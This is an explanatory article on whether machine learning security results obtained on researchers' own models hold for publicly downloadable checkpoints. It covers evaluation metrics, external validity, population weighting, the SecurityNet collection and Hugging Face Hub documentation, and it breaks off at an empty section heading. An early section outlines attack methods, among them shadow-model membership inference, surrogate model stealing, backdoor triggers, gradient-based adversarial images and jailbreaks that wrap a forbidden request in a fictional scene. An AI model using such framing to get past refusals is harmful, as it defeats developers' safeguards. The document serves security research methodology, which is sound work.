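# Whether attack and defence results on a few models hold for publicly available checkpoints

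## Attacks, defences and the models they are tested on

Machine learning security research studies how attackers can make a trained model give wrong answers, reveal private information or produce material its developer wanted to block, and how developers can prevent this. A typical paper proposes one attack or defence, tests it on a few models and reports how well it worked. Researchers often train these models themselves for the test. Millions of other trained models are publicly available to download, and companies build some of them into products. Results from the tested models may not hold for these other models.

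A model here is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, until the function's outputs are close to the desired ones. A checkpoint is a saved set of trained weights that someone can load and run. A public checkpoint is one that anyone can download, whatever its makers trained it for.

The best-known source is the Hugging Face Hub, a hosting site that stores each model in a version-controlled folder of files, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. Public model repositories grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, according to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026). Many uploads come from someone other than the original trainer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of download records, describes a growing layer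 of intermediaries who fine-tune large base models (train them further on new data), quantize them (store their weights at lower precision so that they run on cheaper hardware) or repackage them. Image classifiers, the subject of much security research, also come from software libraries, competition entries and code published with research papers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) collected 910 of them from such places in *SecurityNet*.

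### What the attacker has to work with

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) breaks a threat model down into the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. The literature labels attackers white-box, grey-box or black-box according to their knowledge. Under the definitions in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and training settings. A black-box attacker has almost no knowledge of the system and can only send inputs and read the outputs, as a customer of an online service does. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls anywhere in between.

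Someone who downloads a checkpoint has the architecture and the weights but often not the training data, which makes them a grey-box attacker by NIST's definition. Zhang and colleagues, like many others, call anyone with full access to the model itself a white-box attacker. The missing data matters more than it used to because, as *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports, the share of downloads that went to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. A tester who has the weights can still imitate a black-box attacker by using only the model's outputs.

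### Five kinds of attack and defence

Membership inference is an attempt to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) give the example of a hospital's model trained on the records of people with a certain disease. Anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training set also learns that the patient has the disease. Their attacker has black-box access and receives the probability that the model assigns to every class for each input. The attack works because models often respond differently to training records, typically with more confidence. Overfitting is a common cause and is usually measured by the overfitting gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy.

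In Shokri and colleagues' design, the attacker exploits the difference by training several shadow models, which imitate the target model, on similar data. Because the attacker chose that data, they can label each shadow model's outputs as member or non-member. They then train another model on these labelled outputs to distinguish members from non-members, and apply it to the target model's output on the record in question.

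Model stealing means training a copy of a model, called a surrogate model, on the original's answers to queries. It requires only black-box access. For example, a company might charge for every photograph that its plant-identification service labels, and a rival could submit thousands of photographs, pay for the labels and train a competing model on them. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish this kind of theft from reconnaissance, where the attacker wants the copy in order to prepare other attacks on the original. They also explain why nobody can recover the exact weights from answers alone. In common ReLU networks, multiplying the weights going into a neuron by a positive number and dividing the weights coming out by the same number leaves the answers unchanged. Tests of model stealing use public checkpoints,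 which nobody needs to steal, as stand-ins for models that their owners keep behind paid services.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model, set off by a chosen trigger in the input. For example, a door camera with a backdoor might recognise every employee correctly but also admit any stranger who wears a particular badge. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker usually needs control over some of the training data to plant a backdoor, and control over the input as well to use it. An attacker who controls the training code can also plant one. In backdoor detection, the corresponding defence, the defender has the model and normally some clean inputs, but does not know the trigger. Some detectors search for a suspiciously small change to images that would make the model put them all in the same class. Others filter incoming inputs and flag those on which the model behaves oddly.

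An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model produce a wrong output. The standard example is a stop sign that a vision system misclassifies as a speed limit sign. An attacker with the weights can compute the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error, and shift the pixels in the direction that increases the error. An attacker without the weights can do the same on a surrogate model and try the resulting image on the target.

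Developers usually train language models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to open a neighbour's lock, for example, the user might ask instead for a scene in a novel where a burglar explains the method. This attack requires only access to the chat window. An attacker who has the model's weights can also use a program to search for a string of characters that defeats the refusal, or alter the weights themselves.

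### How researchers score them

Researchers evaluate stolen copies with two measures. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the correct answer. Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, is the share on which the copy gives the same answer as the target model, right or wrong. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of the field, points out that measuring agreement requires no correct labels, because the target's own answers are the standard. The two measures can give different results. If a target labels 80 of 100 photographs correctly, a copy that reproduces all its answers has 100% agreement and 80% accuracy. A copy that labels 90 correctly must differ from the target on at least ten photographs, so its agreement cannot exceed 90%.

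Agreement also depends on the inputs. Jagielski and colleagues define it over a chosen distribution, and a copy that matches its target on ordinary photographs may diverge from it on altered ones. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) examines whether copies with high agreement behave like their targets.

Membership inference needs a different kind of score. The attack usually assigns each record a number, and the attacker declares every record above some threshold a member. The true positive rate is the share of members above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members above it. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never reduces either. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that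 a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

The AUC averages over thresholds that no attacker would use. An attack that flags a third of non-members is of little use to someone who wants to be sure about one patient. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) therefore recommends reporting the true positive rate at a fixed low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. One simple attack, which relies on the model's loss (its error on the record), identified no members at that rate. An experiment in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) suggests how this can happen. About 3,500 non-members had a loss of exactly zero, so a rule that treats low loss as a sign of membership could not bring its false positive rate below roughly 33%. The stricter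 measure has since become common, and *LeakBoost* (2026) treats the AUC as a supplement to it.

To set the false positive rate, the tester needs records known not to be in the training set. If only 0.1% of these records score above the threshold, the false positive rate is 0.1%. *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023) gives the general form of this method.

Precision is the share of records declared members that really are members, and it depends on the base rate, the share of members among all the records the attacker tries. With base rate π, true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR:

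precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

A membership inference attack with a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.1% has a precision of 99% if half of the records it is tested on are from the training set. If only one record in a hundred is, the same attack on the same model has a precision of about 50%. Research set-ups tend to use the more favourable even split. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) formalises membership inference as a game in which a coin flip decides whether the attacker gets a record from the training set or from the wider distribution. The same arithmetic applies to backdoor detectors, where the base rate is the share of models that carry a backdoor.

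Many studies of adversarial images and jailbreaks report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its stated goal. Figures from different papers are hard to compare unless the goal and the attempts match. Suppose a classifier labels 60 of 100 photographs correctly, and an attack makes 30 of those 60 answers wrong without changing any others. Accuracy drops by 30 percentage points, the measure Zhang and colleagues use, but the success rate on the photographs the model first got right is 50%. With jailbreaks, a person or a program also has to decide whether a reply counts as compliance. A judge that counts any reply other than a refusal as compliance will report a higher rate than one that requires usable instructions.

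### Why researchers train their own targets

Zhang and colleagues found that in eleven well-known papers on membership inference and model stealing, the researchers had all trained their target models from scratch. The eleven papers are not a random sample, and not all researchers do this. Jagielski and colleagues, for example, tried one of their stealing attacks on an image classifier that another team had trained on 1 billion images. In a broader survey of experimental practice, Apruzzese and colleagues examined the 88 papers on machine learning attacks or defences that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. They found that 80% reported experiments on benchmarks and 63% dealt with computer vision.

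Cost partly explains why researchers test on small models. It explains less well why they train the models themselves, since downloading a model is cheaper than training even a small one. Jagielski and colleagues cite a language model with 340 million parameters that cost $61,000 in computing per training run. Security researchers who need many targets tend to settle for small architectures and small data sets such as CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 thumbnail photographs in ten classes. They can then afford to retrain the same model with one setting changed, which is the cleanest way to find out whether, say, longer training makes an attack easier, because published checkpoints differ in many respects at once.

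The more stubborn reason is that scoring some attacks requires facts about the training that only the trainer knows for certain.

| Attack or defence | What the tester must know to score it | Whether a public checkpoint comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Which records were in the training set, and comparable records that were not | Only if the publisher disclosed the data |
| Model stealing | The target's answers; correct labels as well, for accuracy | Yes, given a labelled test set |
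| Backdoor detection | Whether the model contains a backdoor | Rarely; the tester must assume that it is clean or plant a backdoor |
| Adversarial examples | The correct labels of the test images | Yes, given a labelled test set |
| Jailbreaks | Whether each reply fulfils the forbidden request | Yes, given someone or something to judge replies |

Membership inference can be difficult to test on a public checkpoint even when the training data is disclosed. Researchers usually split a data set into four equal parts, two to train and test the target model and two to train and test a shadow model. The makers of a public checkpoint have usually trained it on the whole training set, so no unused part is left for the shadow model. Zhang and colleagues got around this by assuming an attacker who already holds part of the real training data. They present the result as a worst case, and most papers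 assume a less powerful attacker.

A researcher who trains a model can plant a backdoor trigger and check whether a detector finds it. Testing the detector on downloaded models that the tester presumes clean can reveal only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would get a perfect score.

### Internal and external validity

A result has internal validity if it is correct for the models tested. It has external validity if it also holds for other models, data or settings.

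Suppose a researcher trains model A, downloads model B and runs a membership inference attack on both. Her non-members are photographs from a newer camera than the one used for the training data, and the AUC is 0.9 on both models. In both cases the attack may have detected the camera rather than membership, so the result lacks internal validity, and testing the second model only repeated the mistake. She then replaces the non-members with photographs from the original camera, and the AUC is 0.8 on A and 0.55 on B. Both figures may well be correct, but a claim based on A alone that the attack works on image classifiers generally would lack external validity.

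Testing on self-trained models makes the first kind of error easier to avoid but the second easier to make. Public checkpoints offer more variety, but testers have to assume more about them. When Zhang and colleagues measured false alarms from backdoor detectors, for instance, they had to assume that the published models had no backdoors. They accept that a thorough study of membership inference usually needs control over training, and recommend adding a few public checkpoints as case studies. That seems sensible, although a few case studies cannot show how often a result holds across millions of models.

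### Two meanings of "transfer"

Security papers use the word "transfer" in two senses that are easy to confuse. In the narrower sense, an example transfers if a researcher alters a photograph until model A misclassifies it and model B then misclassifies the same photograph. Attackers without access to the target's weights depend on this. Jagielski and colleagues care about agreement between a copy and its target partly because more adversarial examples carry over when the two match closely.

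In the wider sense, transferability means that a finding about one model holds for another. To test this, a researcher repeats the method on model B, computing new alterations from B's own weights, and checks whether it works as well as it did on model A. Zhang and colleagues use the word in this sense when they credit one membership inference attack with better "transferability" to unknown models, since that attack does not carry altered inputs from one model to another.

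Whether images altered to fool model A also fool model B is a separate question from whether the attack method works when run directly on B. The images may leave B unaffected even though the method succeeds every time on B. They may also fool B even though the method fails there because B's gradients give the attacker no useful direction. If a study finds that altered images transfer from one surrogate to one target, whether that finding holds for other pairs of models is a question of external validity.

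## Defining the claim, the population and the study design

"The attack works" can mean that some model is vulnerable, that most models are, that the average success rate is x, or that attack A beats attack B. Papers on defences can also be read as claiming that the defence protects every model. Testing three models that the researchers trained themselves may be enough to support one of these claims but provide almost no evidence for another. Claims about most models or about averages also need a target population, the set of models the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about.

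| Claim | Evidence it needs | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Some model is vulnerable | One model on which the attack succeeds in a sound experiment | An error in the experiment; failures on other models do not count against it |
| Most models are vulnerable | A definition of "vulnerable", a target population and a representative sample of it | A representative sample in which clearly fewer than half are vulnerable |
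| The average success rate is x | A target population, a representative sample and a decision on how much each model counts | An estimate whose margin of error excludes x |
| Attack A beats attack B | Both attacks on the same representative models, with the same access, data and computing budget | A fair comparison in which B does as well or better |
| A defence protects every model | A proof, or a test of every model against every attack in scope | One model on which one attack in scope gets through |

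The easiest claim to support is that at least one model is vulnerable. A researcher can train a classifier on 500 photographs until it has memorised all of them, and a membership inference attack on it will very probably succeed. Nobody would deploy such a model, though. Readers usually care whether the attack works on at least one model that people use, and a study that claims this has to test a model in use.

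Which of two attacks works better can depend on the mix of models. In an invented example, attack A succeeds on 90% of overfitted models and 20% of the rest, while attack B succeeds on 60% and 30%. If half of the target population is overfitted, A has the higher overall success rate, 55% to 45%, but if only a tenth is, B does, 33% to 27%. Zhang and colleagues found a milder case among real models. Earlier work had rated two versions of a membership inference attack equally good, but one did better on models that sort images into 1,000 classes.

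One counterexample refutes the claim that a defence protects every model, and reviewers often hold defences to nearly that standard. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that the field judges attacks far more leniently. An attack paper can succeed by showing that one model fails under generous assumptions about the attacker, whereas a defence has to withstand every existing attack and look safe against future ones. Reviewers became strict because researchers have broken many published defences with attacks tailored to them. Eykholt and colleagues reply that a model is one part of a larger system, where a defence that only slows attackers down can give someone time to react.

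The appropriate standard depends partly on who picks the target. If an attacker can search through thousands of models for a weak one, a defence that fails on 5% of them offers little reassurance. A hospital that runs a single model wants to know how likely the defence is to hold for that model, and a 95% chance may be well worth having.

The target population also needs boundaries. "Image classifiers" could mean every classifier anyone has uploaded, including abandoned student exercises, or only those used in commercial products. Zhang and colleagues excluded duplicates, checkpoints that would not load, and checkpoints with extremely low accuracy. Their averages therefore describe distinct, working classifiers, not everything a search of the same sites would find.

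### External validity and its four parts

Researchers in education and the social sciences have worked on this problem for more than sixty years. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, a 1963 chapter on experiments in education, Campbell and Stanley call internal validity the minimum needed to interpret an experiment. External validity, in their account, concerns which populations, settings, treatments and measurements a result extends to. They warn that the features of a study that strengthen one kind of validity often weaken the other, and that nobody can completely answer the question of external validity.

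Their list of threats includes an interaction between the selection of subjects and the effect of the treatment. For example, schools that volunteer to try a new teaching method may have unusually keen teachers, and the method may do less well elsewhere. Similarly, a researcher who tries several versions of an attack on small, overfitted models and keeps the one that works best may end up with an attack that depends on overfitting more than she realises.

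In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) explain why such dependence is normal. A match starts a forest fire only if it stays alight long enough and lands on dry leaves. Most causes likewise produce their effect only under certain other conditions, and researchers rarely know all of them. They also describe endostatin, a drug that shrank tumours in one Boston laboratory. Other teams could not reproduce the effect, even when that laboratory shipped them the drug, until they went there to learn how to make, store and inject it.

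Attack code may require pixel values between 0 and 1, or use a number of training rounds that suits its authors' models. If it fails on a downloaded checkpoint, the tester has to find out whether the checkpoint resists the attack or the settings were wrong.

Shadish and colleagues use a definition of external validity that covers variation in "persons, settings, treatments, and outcomes", much like Campbell and Stanley's list. In machine learning security, models take the place of persons, the settings are the conditions of deployment, the treatments are attacks and defences, and the outcomes are measures such as the AUC. A result can fail to generalise across any of these four.

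The choice of which models to test matters because models respond differently to the same attack. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) traces most concerns about external validity to effects that vary in this way. Each test also relies on a sample of inputs or records, so a success rate measured on ordinary photographs may not hold for the same model on medical scans.

Two attacks with the same name can differ in computing budget, number of queries or what the attacker knows. Eykholt and colleagues examine a published attack on a system that flags suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, wants to open a patient's record unnoticed and makes other requests as cover. When the attacker knew the complete access logs, the attack succeeded for 77% of the target requests and 100% of the covering requests. With partial logs, these rates fell to 70% and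 25%. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that even the partial logs would contain nearly 25,000 requests a week, of which a physician would see about 140. They also doubt that hospital staff could access the detection model, which the attack requires. The 77% may be accurate for the attacker in the experiment but is a poor guide to what a real doctor could do.

The choice of measure similarly limits the conclusion. Researchers drawing conclusions about identified patients or usable instructions should measure those directly rather than rely on the AUC or on how rarely a chatbot refuses.

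Deployment conditions are the hardest part to reproduce. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that a deployed system may transform an input several times before passing it to the model, and that some inputs never reach the model. For example, a network intrusion detector may send traffic that matches a known attack signature to a channel that uses no machine learning. Attackers may not see the model's output, or may get only delayed feedback that other systems have influenced. An attack that needs thousands of immediate outputs could then fail, even though it works on the same checkpoint on a researcher's computer.

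The setting also includes time. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, uses the term "temporal validity" and argues that findings can become a large source of error when the objects of study change quickly. The population of public checkpoints changes quickly. Because the Hugging Face Hub is growing, even a perfect sample from January 2026 would have missed more than a sixth of the models there in August.

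### From tested models to a population average

Many papers deal with external validity in a limitations paragraph warning that the results may not hold for other architectures or data sets. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) find this habit common across the sciences and write that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They want researchers to state instead the assumptions that would justify applying a result to another population.

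Their first example is a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at any given age in both cities, the researcher can take the effect for each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by that group's share of New York's population. The same calculation works for models. The tester divides the target population into groups, or strata, measures the success rate s in each, and weights it by the stratum's share w of the target population:

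average success = w₁·s₁ + w₂·s₂ + … + wₖ·sₖ

The shares add up to 1. The numbers in the following example are invented. A tester counts a membership inference attack as successful on a model if it reaches a preset true positive rate at a low false positive rate. She groups the models by their overfitting gap.

| Overfitting gap | Share of models on which the attack succeeds | Share of uploads | Share of downloads |
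|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 80% | 10% | 50% |
| Medium | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Narrow | 15% | 70% | 10% |

The average is 26.5% when weighted by uploads (0.1 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.7 × 15) and 57.5% when weighted by downloads (0.5 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.1 × 15). The claim that most models are vulnerable therefore holds if every download counts once, but not if every upload does.

A plain average still weights each stratum by the number of models tested from it. If a tester happened to choose six models with a wide gap, three with a medium gap and one with a narrow gap, and the attack did as well on them as on the rest of each stratum, the plain average would be 61.5%. That figure would reflect her selection of models rather than any population that someone had asked about.

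The right weights depend on the decision. A hosting site deciding whether to scan every new upload needs weights based on shares of uploads. Shares of downloads are closer to what people use, but one company may download a checkpoint a thousand times for automated tests while another downloads it once and serves millions of customers. To estimate the risk to those customers, the tester would weight each checkpoint by the number of people or requests it serves. Outsiders can rarely do this because, as Apruzzese and colleagues note, they often cannot observe the models inside deployed systems.

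Even good deployment figures don't measure how severe the harm is. A clinic's model trained on 300 patients' records may have few users, but a successful membership inference attack on it could do more damage than one on a popular dog-breed classifier. A tester can give such models more weight, but should then call the result an index of harm, because it is no longer the share of models on which the attack succeeds.

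Weighting also requires two conditions to hold. First, any systematic difference in outcomes between the tested models and the target population must depend only on characteristics that the researcher has recorded. Second, every combination of those characteristics in the target population must also occur among the tested models. *From Local to Global* (2019), a paper on extrapolating from a natural experiment on fertility, states both conditions formally.

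If a stratum is untested, the second requirement is not met, and no choice of weights can fix that. Suppose the tester in the example never tried a model with a narrow gap. Those models make up 70% of uploads, and their success rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The other two strata contribute 16 percentage points, so the average lies between 16% and 86%. She could drop the missing stratum and rescale the other weights, but this gives 53%, about twice the correct figure in this example. Rescaling amounts to assuming that the untested models behave like the average of the tested ones.

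The untested stratum matters less when models are weighted by downloads. It makes up only 10% of downloads, and the tested strata contribute 56 percentage points to the average success rate, so the average must lie between 56% and 66%. The tester can therefore conclude that the attack succeeds on most models, weighted by downloads, without testing the missing stratum. When the range is too wide to be useful, she has to test models from that stratum or assume something about them, such as that a narrower gap never makes the attack more successful. That assumption would cap the success rate in the missing stratum at 40% and the upload average at 44%.

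The other requirement fails when the strata are based on the wrong characteristic. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this by replacing age with language skills. Suppose age determines how people respond to the treatment, but the researcher has recorded only language skills, which are correlated with age. New Yorkers with a given level of skill may be much younger or older than people with the same level in Los Angeles, and will then respond differently. Weighting by skill would give the wrong answer, however accurate the data on skills.

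Model size could mislead a security researcher in the same way. For example, an attack might succeed on 80% of overfitted models and 20% of others, whatever their size. If three quarters of the small models in the researcher's laboratory are overfitted, she will measure a success rate of 65% on small models. If only a quarter of small public checkpoints are overfitted, the attack would succeed on 35% of them. Her figure is correct for her own models, but more precise data on the sizes of public checkpoints would not make it apply to them. She would need to know their overfitting gap, or whatever else makes the attack succeed.

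Defences can change the characteristic that the tester uses for weighting. For example, some defences against membership inference work by reducing overfitting. A tester who weights the results for defended models by the overfitting gaps of undefended public checkpoints will give too much weight to wide gaps that the defence would have narrowed. Pearl and Bareinboim handle this case separately, and their general formula uses the shares that the target population would have after the treatment, which here is the defence. In practice, the tester can group models by their gap before the defence and measure how well the defended versions in each group resist the attack.

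The choice of strata therefore depends on how the attack works. Pearl and Bareinboim stress that the data alone cannot settle this, because the same figures can fit two causal explanations that call for different formulas. A claim that an attack's success depends only on the overfitting gap and the number of classes may be wrong, but other researchers can check it by comparing results on two checkpoints that match on both, which they cannot do with a general warning about other architectures.

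### Three study designs

The most direct way to learn about public checkpoints is to attack them. This design covers more variety than any other because the tester can include architectures and training methods that she lacks the resources to reproduce. The results also apply directly to models that people can download, so she doesn't have to argue that her test models resemble them.

She gives up control over training in return. If the attack works on 40 checkpoints and fails on 60, she may not be able to tell which differences between them matter. She also depends on the publishers for ground truth about how the models were trained. Zhang and colleagues were more confident that established libraries, such as the torchvision collection of image models, had split training and test data properly, used no extra data and kept out malicious examples. They could not assure this for models from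 less established sources. Sampling only from trusted libraries would give her better ground truth, but those libraries contain mostly well-known architectures and data sets.

Relying on publishers for information about training data matters most in membership inference and backdoor detection, where an error in that information can invalidate the score. For model stealing and adversarial images, testing public checkpoints directly has few drawbacks beyond the loss of experimental control.

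A tester can regain control and ground truth by training her own target models with a public checkpoint's architecture and training recipe. She then knows which records she used and whether she planted a backdoor.

Models that researchers train themselves may not closely resemble public checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect security researchers to tune their targets as carefully as the developers of leading models do, and report that some earlier papers used one set of training settings without further tuning. Even copying the training procedure exactly can produce a different kind of model. For membership inference, the researcher usually has to hold some records back, and a model trained on less data tends to overfit more than the public checkpoint it is meant to represent.

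The researcher can check part of the resemblance by comparing test accuracy and, where the training data is public, the overfitting gap. A close match on these figures supports the claim that the attack would do about as well on the original, if nothing else about the model affects the attack. Pearl and Bareinboim's language example applies here too, since two models can match on every figure she compared and still differ in a property that affects the attack.

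The remaining design combines self-trained models with a few public checkpoints. The researcher uses her own models to work out when and why the attack succeeds, then checks whether the finding holds for models that someone else trained. Zhang and colleagues recommend this design for new methods. They annotated the models in SecurityNet with details such as architecture, number of parameters and training data so that others can find suitable ones quickly.

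Zhang and colleagues found no papers on membership inference or model stealing that had published their target models. Researchers who want to compare a new attack with an old one will therefore usually have to train new target models, and they cannot be sure that the old attack performs as it did in the original paper. Public checkpoints also help with this, since two teams can run their attacks on the same weights.

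The combined design is most informative if the researcher predicts the result before she runs the attack on the public checkpoints. Suppose that on her own models the attack identifies about 8% of members when the overfitting gap is 10 points. She would then predict about 8% on a public checkpoint with the same gap. If the attack identifies only 2%, something other than the gap affects it, her settings do not suit the checkpoint, or she has misjudged which records were in the training set. She can test the settings by retuning the attack, and she can check the training records by asking the publisher or choosing a checkpoint with better documentation.

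A researcher who can test only a few checkpoints should pick ones on which she expects the attack to do unusually well or badly. Three versions of the same popular architecture would mostly repeat one test. If the attack beats guessing on the models with the largest and smallest overfitting gaps she can find, it probably also beats guessing on similar models with gaps in between, as long as its success changes fairly steadily with the gap. The average over these extreme cases would be misleading, so a researcher who wants an average needs a representative sample of public checkpoints instead.

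## Finding and describing public checkpoints

To draw a representative sample of public checkpoints, a tester needs a list of models to draw from (a sampling frame) and enough information about each model to assign it to a stratum. She can start from a collection that researchers have labelled, such as SecurityNet, which has 910 carefully annotated entries, or from a model hub. The Hugging Face Hub has more than 3,000 times as many entries, but many have poor descriptions or none.

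### Building SecurityNet

Zhang and colleagues found most of their models by collecting image data sets and then searching software libraries, competition entries and code repositories for public models trained on each one. The data sets came from Papers with Code, a website that gathered machine learning papers with their code and data, and Kaggle, a site that hosts data science competitions.

Starting the search from public data sets suits security research because every model found comes with a named training set, which a membership inference test requires. However, the search misses models trained on unpublished data, such as when a company trains a classifier on photographs of its own products and uploads only the weights.

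Zhang and colleagues also looked for models in four years of papers from ten leading conferences in security, machine learning and computer vision. They checked every paper from the four security conferences by hand. For the other six, they searched the code-hosting site GitHub for phrases such as "CVPR 2022", the name and year of a computer vision conference. They believe this caught most of the published models, but the search would miss any repository that does not mention the conference. SecurityNet therefore probably covers security papers more completely than papers from the other conferences.

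Zhang and colleagues classified models from papers on security, privacy or safety as security models and all others as benchmark models, including competition entries of uncertain quality. They left out the deliberately backdoored models that accompany backdoor papers because they wanted to run detectors on ordinary public models.

They then removed the duplicates and the broken or very inaccurate checkpoints. They give no numerical cut-off for accuracy, so another team might keep some of the models they rejected.

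Five researchers annotated what was left. Each went through the whole collection alone and proposed categories. Together they discussed the proposals, settled disagreements by discussion and majority vote, and agreed on a codebook, a list of fields with a definition and examples for each. Then they coded the entire collection again. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.915, which measures how far people agree beyond what chance would produce:

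κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two coders who agree on 95% of entries, when chance would make them agree on 40%, have a kappa of 0.55/0.60, or about 0.92. A value this high means the coders applied the codebook consistently. The entries can still be wrong, because coders who copy the same mistake from a publisher's web page will agree with each other.

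The codebook has 13 fields. Six describe the task and the training data: task type, data set, topic, number of training images, number of classes and image dimensions. The other seven describe a paper: its venue, venue type, year and number of authors, and the authors' affiliation, affiliation type and country. Zhang and colleagues also recorded properties of the model, such as the number of parameters.

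The fields about papers refer to the paper that introduced the checkpoint's architecture, not to whoever trained the checkpoint. For example, the year field for a ResNet, a popular type of image classifier, would be 2016 even if someone trained it in 2021. Analysts can therefore use that field to study whether newer architectures are more secure, but not whether newer checkpoints are.

Of the 910 models, 665 are benchmark models and 245 are security models. They cover 220 architectures of 60 types and 42 data sets in 13 categories, with topics such as medical scans, traffic signs and satellite images. The annotations distinguish coarse-grained data sets such as ImageNet-1k, whose 1,000 classes range from animals to park benches, from fine-grained ones such as CUB-200-2011, which contains only birds. ImageNet-1k and CIFAR-10 have the most benchmark models, and most security models are for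 a few small data sets.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all their models run in PyTorch, one of several machine learning frameworks, and that they searched only papers from leading conferences. They still believe the results are representative because the collection is so large. But size can't make up for a gap in the search, since adding more PyTorch models to SecurityNet would still leave it with none from TensorFlow, another widely used framework.

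The collection is also ageing, and its newest type of architecture dates from 2022. Zhang and colleagues promised to add models twice a year and repeated the promise when the paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2024. The counts and kappa in that version were the same as in the October 2023 preprint. In January 2026, their project page still listed a total of 910, with no update noted.

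### What people publish on the Hugging Face Hub

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) counted 1.86 million models on the Hub. They downloaded the metadata through Hugging Face's programming interface in lists of up to 1,000 models, then fetched the model cards, which are documentation pages that publishers can attach to their models, one at a time. The metadata include each model's name, task, software library, creation date and number of downloads, along with tags such as licence, language and parent model. Without the cards, the data set takes up about 500 megabytes, so a tester can keep a sampling frame for the entire Hub on a laptop.

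Such a list goes out of date quickly. On 1 October 2022, the Hub had 74,970 model repositories, according to *What's documented in AI?* (2024). By August 2026 it had almost forty times as many, and more than a third of these were missing from Laufer and colleagues' census.

Text generation was the most common task in that census, but the most downloaded model was an image classifier that detects explicit pictures. Laufer and colleagues suggest that people use it for content moderation. A sample of uploads might easily leave out this classifier, while a sample weighted by downloads would almost certainly include it.

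*What's documented in AI?* reports that in October 2022, the 42.8% of repositories with a model card drew 90.5% of all downloads. These proportions may have changed as the Hub grew, but a tester who cares about use can probably still ignore a large share of uploads and cover most downloads.

Download counts also understate the influence of base models. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that for half of the models with known descendants, the descendants together had more downloads than the model itself. They propose adding up the downloads of a model and all its descendants. The sum shows how many downloads a flaw in the base model could affect if the flaw survives later changes to the weights.

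Besides fine-tuning and quantizing, publishers derive new models by training adapters, which are small sets of extra weights used with an existing model, and by merging, which combines the weights of two or more models. Laufer and colleagues give the example of IBM's language model granite-3.1, from which publishers had derived 146 others. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, of which 13 were quantized copies and five were fine-tuned versions. Only two of the fine-tuned versions had descendants. The family spanned five generations, while some others reached nearly 40 generations.

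Vision models have flatter family trees than language models. Among more than 314,000 models that Horwitz and colleagues analysed, over 96% of the vision models were one step from the base model, compared with 55% of the language models. Merging was about 35 times more common among language models, and quantized copies, which were very rare among vision models, were also common. A random sample of 100 language models may therefore include many close relatives and provide far fewer than 100 independent tests.

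### Missing and misleading documentation

Estimates of how many models have a card disagree. Laufer and colleagues retrieved 1,247,149 cards, covering 67% of the models in their census. Horwitz and colleagues, also writing in 2025, say in one place that over 60% of models lack a card and in another that over 50% do. They cite earlier papers for the higher figure, so it may describe an older state of the Hub.

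The direct count by Laufer and colleagues is the better guide to how many cards exist, but it includes cards as short as 11 characters. The median length is about 240 words. A derived model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated".

Even when a model has a card, much of the information a security tester wants is missing. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 15% of models on the Hub report their accuracy. Without that figure, a tester who gets poor accuracy from a downloaded classifier cannot easily tell whether the model is weak or she prepared the images incorrectly.

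Poor documentation also makes models hard to find. *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* (2023) reports that almost 30% of models had no tags, so a search by task would have missed them. Horwitz and colleagues searched the Hub for "peacock", an ImageNet class, and got fewer than 100 results, although tens of thousands of models are trained on ImageNet. A sample built from keyword searches would therefore favour publishers who write detailed descriptions, and those publishers may also train their models more carefully.

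Some metadata are misleading. Hugging Face began recording creation dates in March 2022 and assigned that start date to every older model, so a tester who groups models by age cannot tell a 2019 checkpoint from one uploaded in early 2022.

A checkpoint's licence can also be misleading. In about 15% of the parent–child pairs that Laufer and colleagues examined, the child had a different licence from its parent, often a less restrictive one. Some of these changes may breach the parent's licence. A tester should check the licences of a checkpoint's ancestors as well as its own before she republishes it with her results.

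### Working out which models are related

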